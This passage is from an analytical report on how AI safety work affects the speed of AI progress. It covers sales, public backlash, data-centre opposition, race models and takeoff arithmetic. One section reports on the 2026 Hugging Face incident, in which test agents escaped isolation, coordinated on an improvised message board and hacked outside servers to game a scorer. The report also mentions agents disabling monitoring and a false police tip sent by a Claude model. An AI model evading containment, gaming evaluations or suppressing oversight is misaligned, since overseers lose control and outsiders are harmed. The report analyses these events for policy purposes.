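Both leading American developers present safety as a reason to buy. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra's better alignment as a reason to delegate more work to it. According to Rijo's article on Opus 5.5, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that Claude is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty, and that this is part of why businesses choose it.

The same document also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. According to the document, Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which would attract even buyers who did not care about safety. The risks it lists for customers include confident wrong answers, changing usage limits, and the withdrawal of older models that customers have built their work around. A safety team might help with the first, but the other two depend on whether customers can rely on the company.

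Some observers explain Anthropic's success in other ways. Axios attributed its lead in June largely to an early focus on business customers. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. On that view, safety could help Anthropic commercially even if no customer chose Claude because it was safer.

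Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter also suggests that product quality matters more than a reputation for safety. Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to models that users disliked and a strong rival, Astra, along with concerns about how Fable retains data and perhaps a seasonal dip. Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. If safety failures drove customers' choices, OpenAI should have done worse. But the comparison is weak evidence, because Anthropic also disclosed incidents of its own in July, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter.

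A better test would be a case where a company's safety stance changed its sales while its models stayed the same. Anthropic's dispute with the US government comes closest. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost government business because of these safety restrictions, and it warned in the prospectus that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

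Anthropic's total revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, so any such losses were small compared with the growth in demand. Some customers may even have bought more because they admired the refusal. Sales figures alone cannot show whether they did, because the company was also improving its products. Anthropic could learn more by comparing its records of customers who sell to the government with those of similar customers who do not.

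Critics say Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation for safety. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in challenging Anthropic's use of "safety" branding while the company tries to build AI that improves itself. They published their statement on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on their first day.

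## Safety failures and public backlash

A safety failure can slow AI progress through public backlash as well as lost sales. A serious incident can alarm the public and lead to lawsuits, new rules, opposition to data centres, or restraint by the developers themselves. Many of these responses do not affect the compute, training or research that advance AI capabilities. For example, a lawsuit over what a chatbot told a teenager may cost a developer a lot of money without delaying any training runs.

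The table gives rough timings for each response.

| Response to a failure | What it reduces | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A developer stops or restricts its own work | Training, experiments, staff use of new models | Days |
| Official investigation | Time of managers and security engineers | Weeks |
| Lawsuit | Money, or research itself if a court orders changes | Often years |
| Rules for AI products | Revenue, and later compute | Months to years |
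| Rules for training or internal use | Time on the critical path | Usually a year or more |
| Refusal of a data centre | Compute | When the site would have opened, often years later |

The slower responses may come too late to affect a fast takeoff. A county's ban on new data centres, for example, does not affect chips already running elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got around both restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face's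 servers while looking for help with their tasks.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had seen limited internal data and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

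Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They had worked out how to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Others joined in even though they recognised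 that it was outside their task.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR stands by its findings but admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

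OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and those on call decided the test could continue. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. Engineers made repairs and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for the response had not understood the message board's significance. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began four days later.

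OpenAI is pausing some training, tightening isolation and extending its monitoring to tests like this one. It is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. It is setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Some preventive measures would have taken little effort. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, giving the model ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

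### Investigations, disclosures and lawsuits

State governments reacted within weeks. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama then issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The subpoena therefore did not cause the slowdown, though the states' earlier letter may have added to the pressure.

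In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. KQED reported at the time that Transluce, an AI evaluator, had also found agents, apparently OpenAI's, trying and failing to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Anthropic similarly disclosed on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. One Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes some tests less realistic but leaves the company's chips free for other research.

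California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation. The state also alleges that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

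California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, about half the value of the free computing credits that METR used in its investigation. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. But the state's other requests could affect research more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits those practices produced. An order restricting how the company trains or tests models would directly affect capability progress, but the case has only begun, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after California filed it.

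Lawsuits can also affect what companies disclose. According to Boone, Bonta cited an October report in which OpenAI said that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that expects its disclosures to be cited in a legal complaint has a reason to publish less. But California argues that OpenAI disclosed too little, and penalties for concealment could push companies to disclose more.

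### Public opinion

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down before these events. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in early May, 71% said "too fast". A poll a few weeks later found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

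In October, an AP-NORC poll found that most adults still thought AI was developing too fast. The pollsters asked different questions, so their results cannot show whether the summer's incidents changed many minds. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults said they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. People can want AI development to slow down and still use AI, so public alarm does not necessarily reduce a developer's revenue.

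Voters had little chance in the November midterm elections to decide how companies train models, but some could vote on data centres. In *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centres, counted 17 ballot measures that had advanced during the year, on matters such as zoning, noise, and energy and water use. Before the vote, it found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decided elections, but both parties were treating data centres as an election issue.

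### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition is the form of backlash that most directly threatens the supply of compute. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that this opposition blocked or delayed projects worth about as much in three months as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's lower count for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports third-quarter figures from Relae, which counted only cancellations. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reached a much higher total using public records and financial information.

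| Period in 2026 | What the tracker counted | Projects | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |
| January to early October | Cancelled | Not given | Over $260 billion | Heatmap |

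None of these totals measures lost compute. A company refused permission in one county may build in another, a delayed site may still open, and some announced projects would not have gone ahead anyway. Of the 16 cancelled projects in Relae's count, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

The resistance also has little to do with rogue agents. The largest quarter in Data Center Watch's figures came before the Hugging Face incident. Relae's count of cancellations more than doubled from a year earlier, but opposition had been growing long before July. Communities mostly object to the use of water, electricity and land, and a better-aligned model would not need less cooling water. Independence County in Arkansas, for example, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had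 proposed a specific project there. Distrust of AI companies may help campaigners recruit supporters, but nobody has measured how much.

Statewide restrictions could have more effect than scattered local refusals, because a developer cannot avoid them by moving to the next county. Maine's House came within one vote of a statewide ban early in the year. New York has since introduced a moratorium on the largest new data centres, and the governor of Texas ordered an audit and a pause in grid connections. The planning news site that published McLaren's article reported after the midterms that some leading House Democrats wanted a national moratorium.

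So far, construction has kept growing. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the cancellations as real but only part of what is happening. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that the property company's figures for the first half of the year show record construction and a vacancy rate of only 1.4% in the main US markets. The low vacancy rate reflects strong demand, but it also means that developers have little spare capacity to replace a site they lose.

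If opposition left developers with 10% less compute in 2028 than they would otherwise have had, they would be about five weeks behind schedule, assuming compute still triples every year.

### What backlash has slowed so far

The clearest slowdown came from the developers' own pauses and restrictions, which probably delayed some frontier research by weeks. This delay is hard to attribute entirely to public backlash, because OpenAI had lost control of agents on its own research systems and would have had to fix the problem even if nobody outside the company had found out. Public pressure may have made the company stop more work, or stop it for longer, but the available records do not separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of the safety failure itself.

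No public evidence shows that a lawsuit or new rule prompted by these incidents has yet delayed a frontier training run. The lost data centres could matter more, but mostly in later years, and much of that loss would have happened without the incidents.

### Nuclear power, robotaxis and rockets

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry stopped by an accident. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but the regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then tightened its rules. American utilities did not open a reactor ordered after the accident until 2023.

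But reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident. US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising, partly due to earlier safety rules. Plants already under construction kept the industry growing for another decade, from about 70 operable reactors in 1979 to 112 in 1990, according to the US Energy Information Administration. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites US restrictions on nuclear power as an example of regulation that effectively stopped an industry. The figures suggest that the accident was only partly to blame, and that its effect on the number of working plants took years to appear.

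The robotaxi company Cruise stopped much faster. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise then halted driverless service nationwide. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

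Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week in the summer of 2023 to 100,000 a year later and 250,000 by April 2025. The failure that ended Cruise's business therefore did little to stop driverless taxis from spreading, though they might have spread faster with Cruise still operating.

SpaceX recovered quickly from two Falcon 9 accidents. One rocket broke up in flight in June 2015, and another exploded on the launch pad in September 2016, destroying a customer's satellite. SpaceX resumed flights about six months after the first accident and about four and a half months after the second. It launched 8 Falcon 9s in 2016 and 18 in 2017.

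The size of the harm does not explain these differences, since Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths. SpaceX's accidents destroyed cargo whose owners had accepted the risk, and engineers could find a fault, fix it and show that the rocket worked on the next launch. Nuclear operators had to reassure people who had never agreed to live with the danger, and each new plant needed official permission and years of expensive construction. Cruise also lost the trust of the agency that issued its permits, while Waymo offered the public and regulators an alternative.

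AI only partly resembles each of these industries. Data centres are the closest match to nuclear plants, because they need land, power and local consent. Training runs don't each need a comparable permit, and developers can often change a model within weeks. They can also keep using a model for research after withdrawing it from the public, while a taxi company has little use for a grounded fleet. But many products may depend on one model, and an agent that causes trouble in tests may have a general tendency that is harder to find than a broken rocket part. An AI disaster could also do harm on a scale that none of these industries had to face.

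### Whether preventing accidents speeds up progress

Safety work could speed up AI progress in the long run if it prevents accidents that would lead to long halts. The net effect depends on how often accidents would otherwise happen and how long they would delay progress. Precautions that slow progress by 1% lose about 3.65 days a year. If each accident would delay the frontier by 30 days, these precautions save time overall only if they prevent at least one accident every eight years or so. If an accident would halt the whole industry for two years, preventing one every 200 years is enough.

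The case is therefore strongest for rare accidents that would bring restrictions on every developer. Such restrictions can last for decades. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that concern about safety or ethics has apparently slowed, including vaccines against strep A. The US banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. An accident that halts only one company, as happened with Cruise, slows the frontier much less because rivals carry on.

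Preventing the Hugging Face incident would have saved time. Monitoring one more set of tests would have used some compute, whereas responding to the incident took up many engineers and delayed OpenAI's largest training run. But without the incident, OpenAI might have kept running stronger models with the same gaps in its safeguards.

The main objection to counting prevention as a pure gain in speed is that small, visible failures may bring the caution that prevents large ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one we get. If so, a developer that had avoided it could have moved faster for a few months and then run into something far worse.

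The weeks before the attack do not fit this view well, however. OpenAI had smaller failures in May, June and early July, and none of them led it to fix the underlying problem. It changed course after a break-in at an outside company had become public. Small failures seem to bring caution only if someone recognises what they mean and has the authority to stop the work. A developer can get some of the same warning from deliberate tests that cannot harm outsiders, provided it keeps them contained and acts on the results.

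Backlash can also slow the developers that already care about safety. Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI developers would mostly hurt these companies and give the lead to rivals that care less. Pressuring a single developer has the same weakness, but a rule that binds all developers avoids it, at least within one country.

A developer can reduce small accidents by closing loopholes one by one, but only until a more capable model finds a new loophole. Although training away the tendency to cheat takes longer, it also lowers the risk of a severe accident, which would halt development the longest.

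## How developers set their speed when safety becomes cheaper

Better safety methods make it less dangerous to move fast, so a developer may respond by moving faster, an effect called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive model of AI competition, compares this to the effect of seatbelts and bicycle helmets. People who feel protected take more risks, which usually reduces the benefit of the protection without cancelling it.

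Suppose a developer accepts a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and better monitoring halves that risk at any given speed. If the developer keeps its old pace, the risk falls to 1%. If it speeds up until the risk is 2% again, it has used the whole benefit to go faster. When risk is proportional to speed, the developer would have to more than double its pace to push the risk above 2%.

Safety work already helps determine how fast OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI. In 2026, both companies made the start of a large training run depend on progress in safety or security, so faster safety work could let such runs start sooner.

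### Two kinds of cheaper safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition affects caution. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals.

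In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e on average. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

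If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. When e and µ both equal 1, s is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, and the risk rises to 75% with four.

The alignment tax, or the performance a team loses by taking precautions, can fall. If precautions set a team back half as far in the race, the effect is the same as doubling µ. Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher µ always lowers the risk. In the example with four teams, doubling it cuts the risk from 75% to 50%. A lower alignment tax therefore makes these teams more careful.

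Safety research can also make carelessness less dangerous. Suppose it leaves only a fraction q of the original danger at every level of precautions, so the risk of disaster is q(1 − s). The 2013 paper does not cover this case, but the same reasoning gives

risk = 1 − qµ/(en)

as long as the teams still take some precautions. The table shows the result for the two-team example.

| Danger remaining (q) | Precautions chosen (s) | Risk of disaster |
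|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 0 | 30% |

Removing a fifth of the danger raises the risk from 50% to 60%, because cutting corners now adds less risk and competition drives the teams to cut more of them. Once they have no precautions left to cut, further safety research lowers the risk, but it has to remove more than half of the original danger before the risk falls below 50%.

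### When a safety improvement raises total risk

Robert Trager and four co-authors built the model behind Modeling Cooperation's web app. In the model, developers choose how much performance to aim for, and higher performance brings more risk. If a developer has been holding back for safety, a safety breakthrough gives it a reason to aim higher, and competition can cancel the entire safety benefit. If a developer is already so reckless that more performance would be prohibitively expensive, it can raise performance only a little in response, so safety improvements always reduce risk.

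Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. Such an increase requires the safety improvement to work at every level of performance, as in the table above, and also depends on a particular formula for who wins. Partial compensation requires much weaker assumptions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds a net increase in a different model. Two states compete to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

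The draft's example starts with one state ahead and enmity fairly low, at 0.3. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time, both states deploy it. Above about 20%, both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy the weaker version. A safety improvement that lowers the danger from 21% to 16% therefore makes both states switch to the powerful version. With the draft's other settings, this raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

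In this model, a safety improvement raises total risk when it leads competitors to deploy something they would otherwise have held back, without making that deployment safe. Once they deploy the most powerful version at every stage, any further improvement reduces risk. Competitors reach that point sooner when there is more enmity between them, so safety research is more likely to help when they are already reckless.

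The leading AI companies are probably somewhere in between. They gave up some speed for safety when they paused, and they could regain some of that speed.

### The speed a planner would choose

A developer that speeds up when danger falls is not necessarily reckless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing labs with a planner that sets one pace for all of them. In the paper, takeoff runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

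Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage less dangerous, so a slower takeoff is usually safer. The planner keeps slowing down until another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate r.

A competing lab stops slowing down much earlier, when another month still reduces the hazard by

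N·r + κ(N − 1)π ≈ 8.3 percentage points

N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start helps a lab win the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second term reflects each lab's hope of taking the prize from its rivals.

The table shows what happens when safety research becomes more productive. The takeoff times follow from Gan's equation and the research shares the labs or the planner would choose.

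| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their old speed | Competing labs | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 18 months, 75% risk | 69 months, 5.8% risk |
| 25% higher | 63% | 17 months, 66% risk | 58 months, 4.9% risk |
| Doubled | 32% | 15 months, 44% risk | 40 months, 3.5% risk |

The competing labs lose between a quarter and a third of the safety gain by speeding up. The planner speeds up by many more months than the labs do, because it has already made takeoff fairly safe and has more to gain from finishing sooner.

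These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan assumed several of the inputs, and the planner cuts capability research to an implausible 0.06% of compute. The planner also maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone else.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, reaches a similar rule by weighing the harms of waiting. Each year of delay, people die whom safe superintelligence might have saved, and civilisation remains exposed to other threats. He roughly estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Under this rule, rapid safety progress is a reason to keep waiting, and a planner should go ahead once that progress slows enough.

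Growing wealth may instead encourage caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes growth models by Jones and Aschenbrenner in which richer societies accept slower growth for a better chance of survival, because extra consumption matters less to them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly argues that capability research increases the amount a reasonable developer will spend on safety.

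### Whether a careful leader slows the frontier

A developer that slows down delays the frontier only until a rival overtakes it, but the change in who leads could last longer. When safety measures are voluntary, only careful developers adopt the expensive ones. Reckless developers may then attract more investment and use their stronger models to pull further ahead.

Gan's model suggests that restraint by one lab achieves little. If one of the model's three labs almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of compute, since they face less competition for the prize. By the model's equation, the first lab to complete takeoff then does so in about 20 months instead of 18. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, mostly because the restrained lab adds almost no danger. Applying the same limit to all three labs would reduce the risk by about four times as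 much.

The labs in Gan's model each do their own research, but real followers also copy the leader. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On these figures, Chinese developers would advance at a third to two-thirds of their usual pace during the halt.

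The estimate is a judgement by forecasters, and it assumes that every American company stops. If only one stopped, its American rivals would continue their research, and Chinese developers could still copy them. Followers' dependence on the leader is therefore a better argument for a national limit than for restraint by a single company. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies could speed up again if China was about to overtake them. It also warns that these companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so slowing down while improving security might even increase the American lead.

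Carlsmith looks at how quickly a rival with less compute could catch up with a leader that pauses. The compute needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would run fewer experiments, but automated research could speed it up.

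Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer uses its advantage for safety without falling behind, from dropping out of the race. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Dropping out leaves the danger from other developers in place, though the developer that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research that others can use. Carlsmith also warns that restraint by democracies could give authoritarian states an advantage.

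Slowing down also changes how rivals behave. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable laggard that badly wants to win takes more risks than it would if it were level with the leader. Letting such a laggard catch up can therefore make the race safer, but catching up makes the race more dangerous if the laggard had been too weak or too indifferent to take risks. In a behavioural experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous move, so a developer that acts carefully may encourage its rivals to do the same.

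### When restraint is the best response

Carlsmith argues that AI development may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In one example, a country that rushes to build superintelligence alone faces a 50% risk of extinction, compared with 10% if neither country rushes.

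Suppose a country values a future that it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at v, and extinction at 0. A future in which neither country rushed is worth the average of 1 and v. If the rival holds back, rushing has an expected value of 0.5 and restraint has an expected value of 0.45(1 + v). Restraint is better as long as v is above about 0.11, so even fairly hostile countries should prefer it.

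If safety research then cuts both risks by 60%, to 20% and 4%, rushing is worth 0.8 and restraint is worth 0.48(1 + v), so restraint is now better only if v is above about 0.67. Safety research can therefore undermine cooperation that depended on fear of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that low danger favours racing. In their model, two firms face a risk of disaster whenever the better firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. When the threshold rises faster, firms give up less by staying within it, so restraint is easier to sustain. If both firms stay within it, the better firm's capability grows exactly as fast as the threshold, and faster safety research speeds up capability progress by the same amount without adding risk. But if danger grows in proportion to how far capability exceeds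 the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

Restraint also depends on how well firms can monitor each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that want to stop only if their rivals stop, and finds that poor monitoring can lead them into a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

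Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, finding that disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capability. The teams in their model choose precautions only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward a rival's restraint or respond when it ends. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. Transparency seems most useful when developers can check one another's pace repeatedly and adjust their own.

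## Adding safety costs and delays to a takeoff model

A forecaster who has estimated how much safety work developers will do can use the growth equation to convert that estimate into months of delay. The delay depends as much on the form of the work as on the amount. Giving up a share of research compute slows every stage of takeoff by the same proportion. Waiting before using each new model slows progress only a little at first, but much more later, when models would otherwise follow one another within weeks.

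The worked examples below use λ = 0.5 unless another value is given. They illustrate how each cost behaves and don't predict how long takeoff will take.

### A share of research compute

If safety work takes a share τ of the compute that would otherwise go to capability research, C shrinks to (1 − τ)·C, and

new growth rate = old growth rate × (1 − τ)^λ

With τ at 0.2, growth falls to 0.89 of its old rate, and a 12-month takeoff takes 13.4 months. If λ were 1, the same takeoff would take 15 months. This value of τ is slightly higher than the one-sixth that OpenAI's monitoring would take up if it covered all research compute.

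These figures assume a fixed stock of chips. If compute instead triples over the year, the takeoff lasts 13.1 months. At that growth rate, the delay is always less than the 2.4 months compute takes to grow by a quarter, however long the takeoff lasts.

A developer can take compute for safety from capability research or from customers, but only compute taken from capability research counts towards τ. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how late any capability arrives. In this model, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before if the compute comes from customers, and takeoff ends later if it comes from capability research. A later end gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers also wait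 longer for the better services the finished technology brings.

In Gan's baseline, full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Diverting compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on, lowers this to 51%, and the best rule tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. A developer could therefore do a lot of safety work with τ close to zero. But the model assumes the supply of chips is already committed, so it leaves out the possibility that lost sales would reduce that supply in a takeoff lasting several years.

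A safety share that keeps rising has a larger effect than a constant one, because it reduces the growth of research compute as well as its level. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which algorithms improve through experiments that need compute, and progress cannot accelerate through software alone. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. If total compute triples every year, safety work would have this effect only if the share left for capability research shrank by 42% a year, for example from 64% to 37% and then to 21%.

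The growth equation probably understates the effect of very large cuts, because it covers only the search for better software. A developer that loses most of its chips finds improvements more slowly and also needs longer to train a model that uses them.

### A wait for every new model

Suppose a developer builds its next model in six months, and each later generation takes 30% less time than the one before. Ten generations take 19.4 months. If all work stops for a month and a half after each generation, perhaps for safety tests, the ten pauses add 15 months and the total rises to 34.4 months.

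Each wait is the same length, but it has a larger relative effect on later generations because they are shorter. The first generation takes 25% longer, the fifth about twice as long, and the tenth, which would otherwise have needed only a week, about seven times as long. Together, the last five generations take more than ten months instead of less than three.

The wait limits the developer to at most eight generations a year, whereas without it the developer could finish any number of generations within 20 months.

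If researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait instead of stopping, the loss falls from 1.5 months to about two weeks per generation, because each model in this example makes research about 1.43 times as fast as the last. By the sixth generation, researchers using the old model could finish building the next model before the wait ended. The developer would then have several newer models waiting at once, and the gap between the permitted model and the newest would be the important quantity.

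### A minimum age for research models

A rule might let developers use AI for research only if the model is at least L years old. If software grows at a rate g, it improves by a factor of e^(gL) over that time. The permitted model is worse than the newest one by the same factor, and so is the research workforce that it provides. Growth therefore solves

g = g0·exp(−λ·g·L)

where g0 is the growth rate that the developer would have at the same stage without the rule. The unknown g appears on both sides because slower progress also narrows the gap between old and new models. It is easy to find by guessing a value, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result.

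With a nine-month rule (L = 0.75), software that would have improved threefold in a year improves about 2.25-fold. A tenfold yearly improvement falls to about fourfold, and a hundredfold improvement to about eightfold.

The next table compares how much longer a tenfold improvement in software takes under this rule and with a fifth less research compute.

| Yearly software progress without safety costs | Time for a tenfold improvement | Extra time with 20% less research compute | Extra time with a 60-day minimum age | Extra time with a nine-month minimum age |
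|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.2 months | 8.9 months |
| Tenfold | 12 months | 1.4 months | 2.1 months | 8.1 months |
| Hundredfold | 6 months | 0.7 months | 2.0 months | 7.2 months |

Faster progress shortens the delay from losing compute but hardly changes the delay from a minimum model age. It makes the permitted models more outdated, but the developer also spends less time at each stage, and these two effects nearly cancel. The delay from a minimum age is therefore largest relative to the length of takeoff when takeoff is fast.

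The formula somewhat overstates the delay. It applies the age limit to the whole research workforce, although people would still do some of the work and experiments could use the latest software. It also assumes steady growth over the past L years. In an accelerating takeoff, progress was slower over most of that period, so the permitted model is less outdated than the formula implies.

### The gain in reliability that would offset the cost

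More reliable AI researchers enter the equation with the opposite sign. If safety work makes each unit of research compute a fraction ρ more useful, growth changes by a factor of

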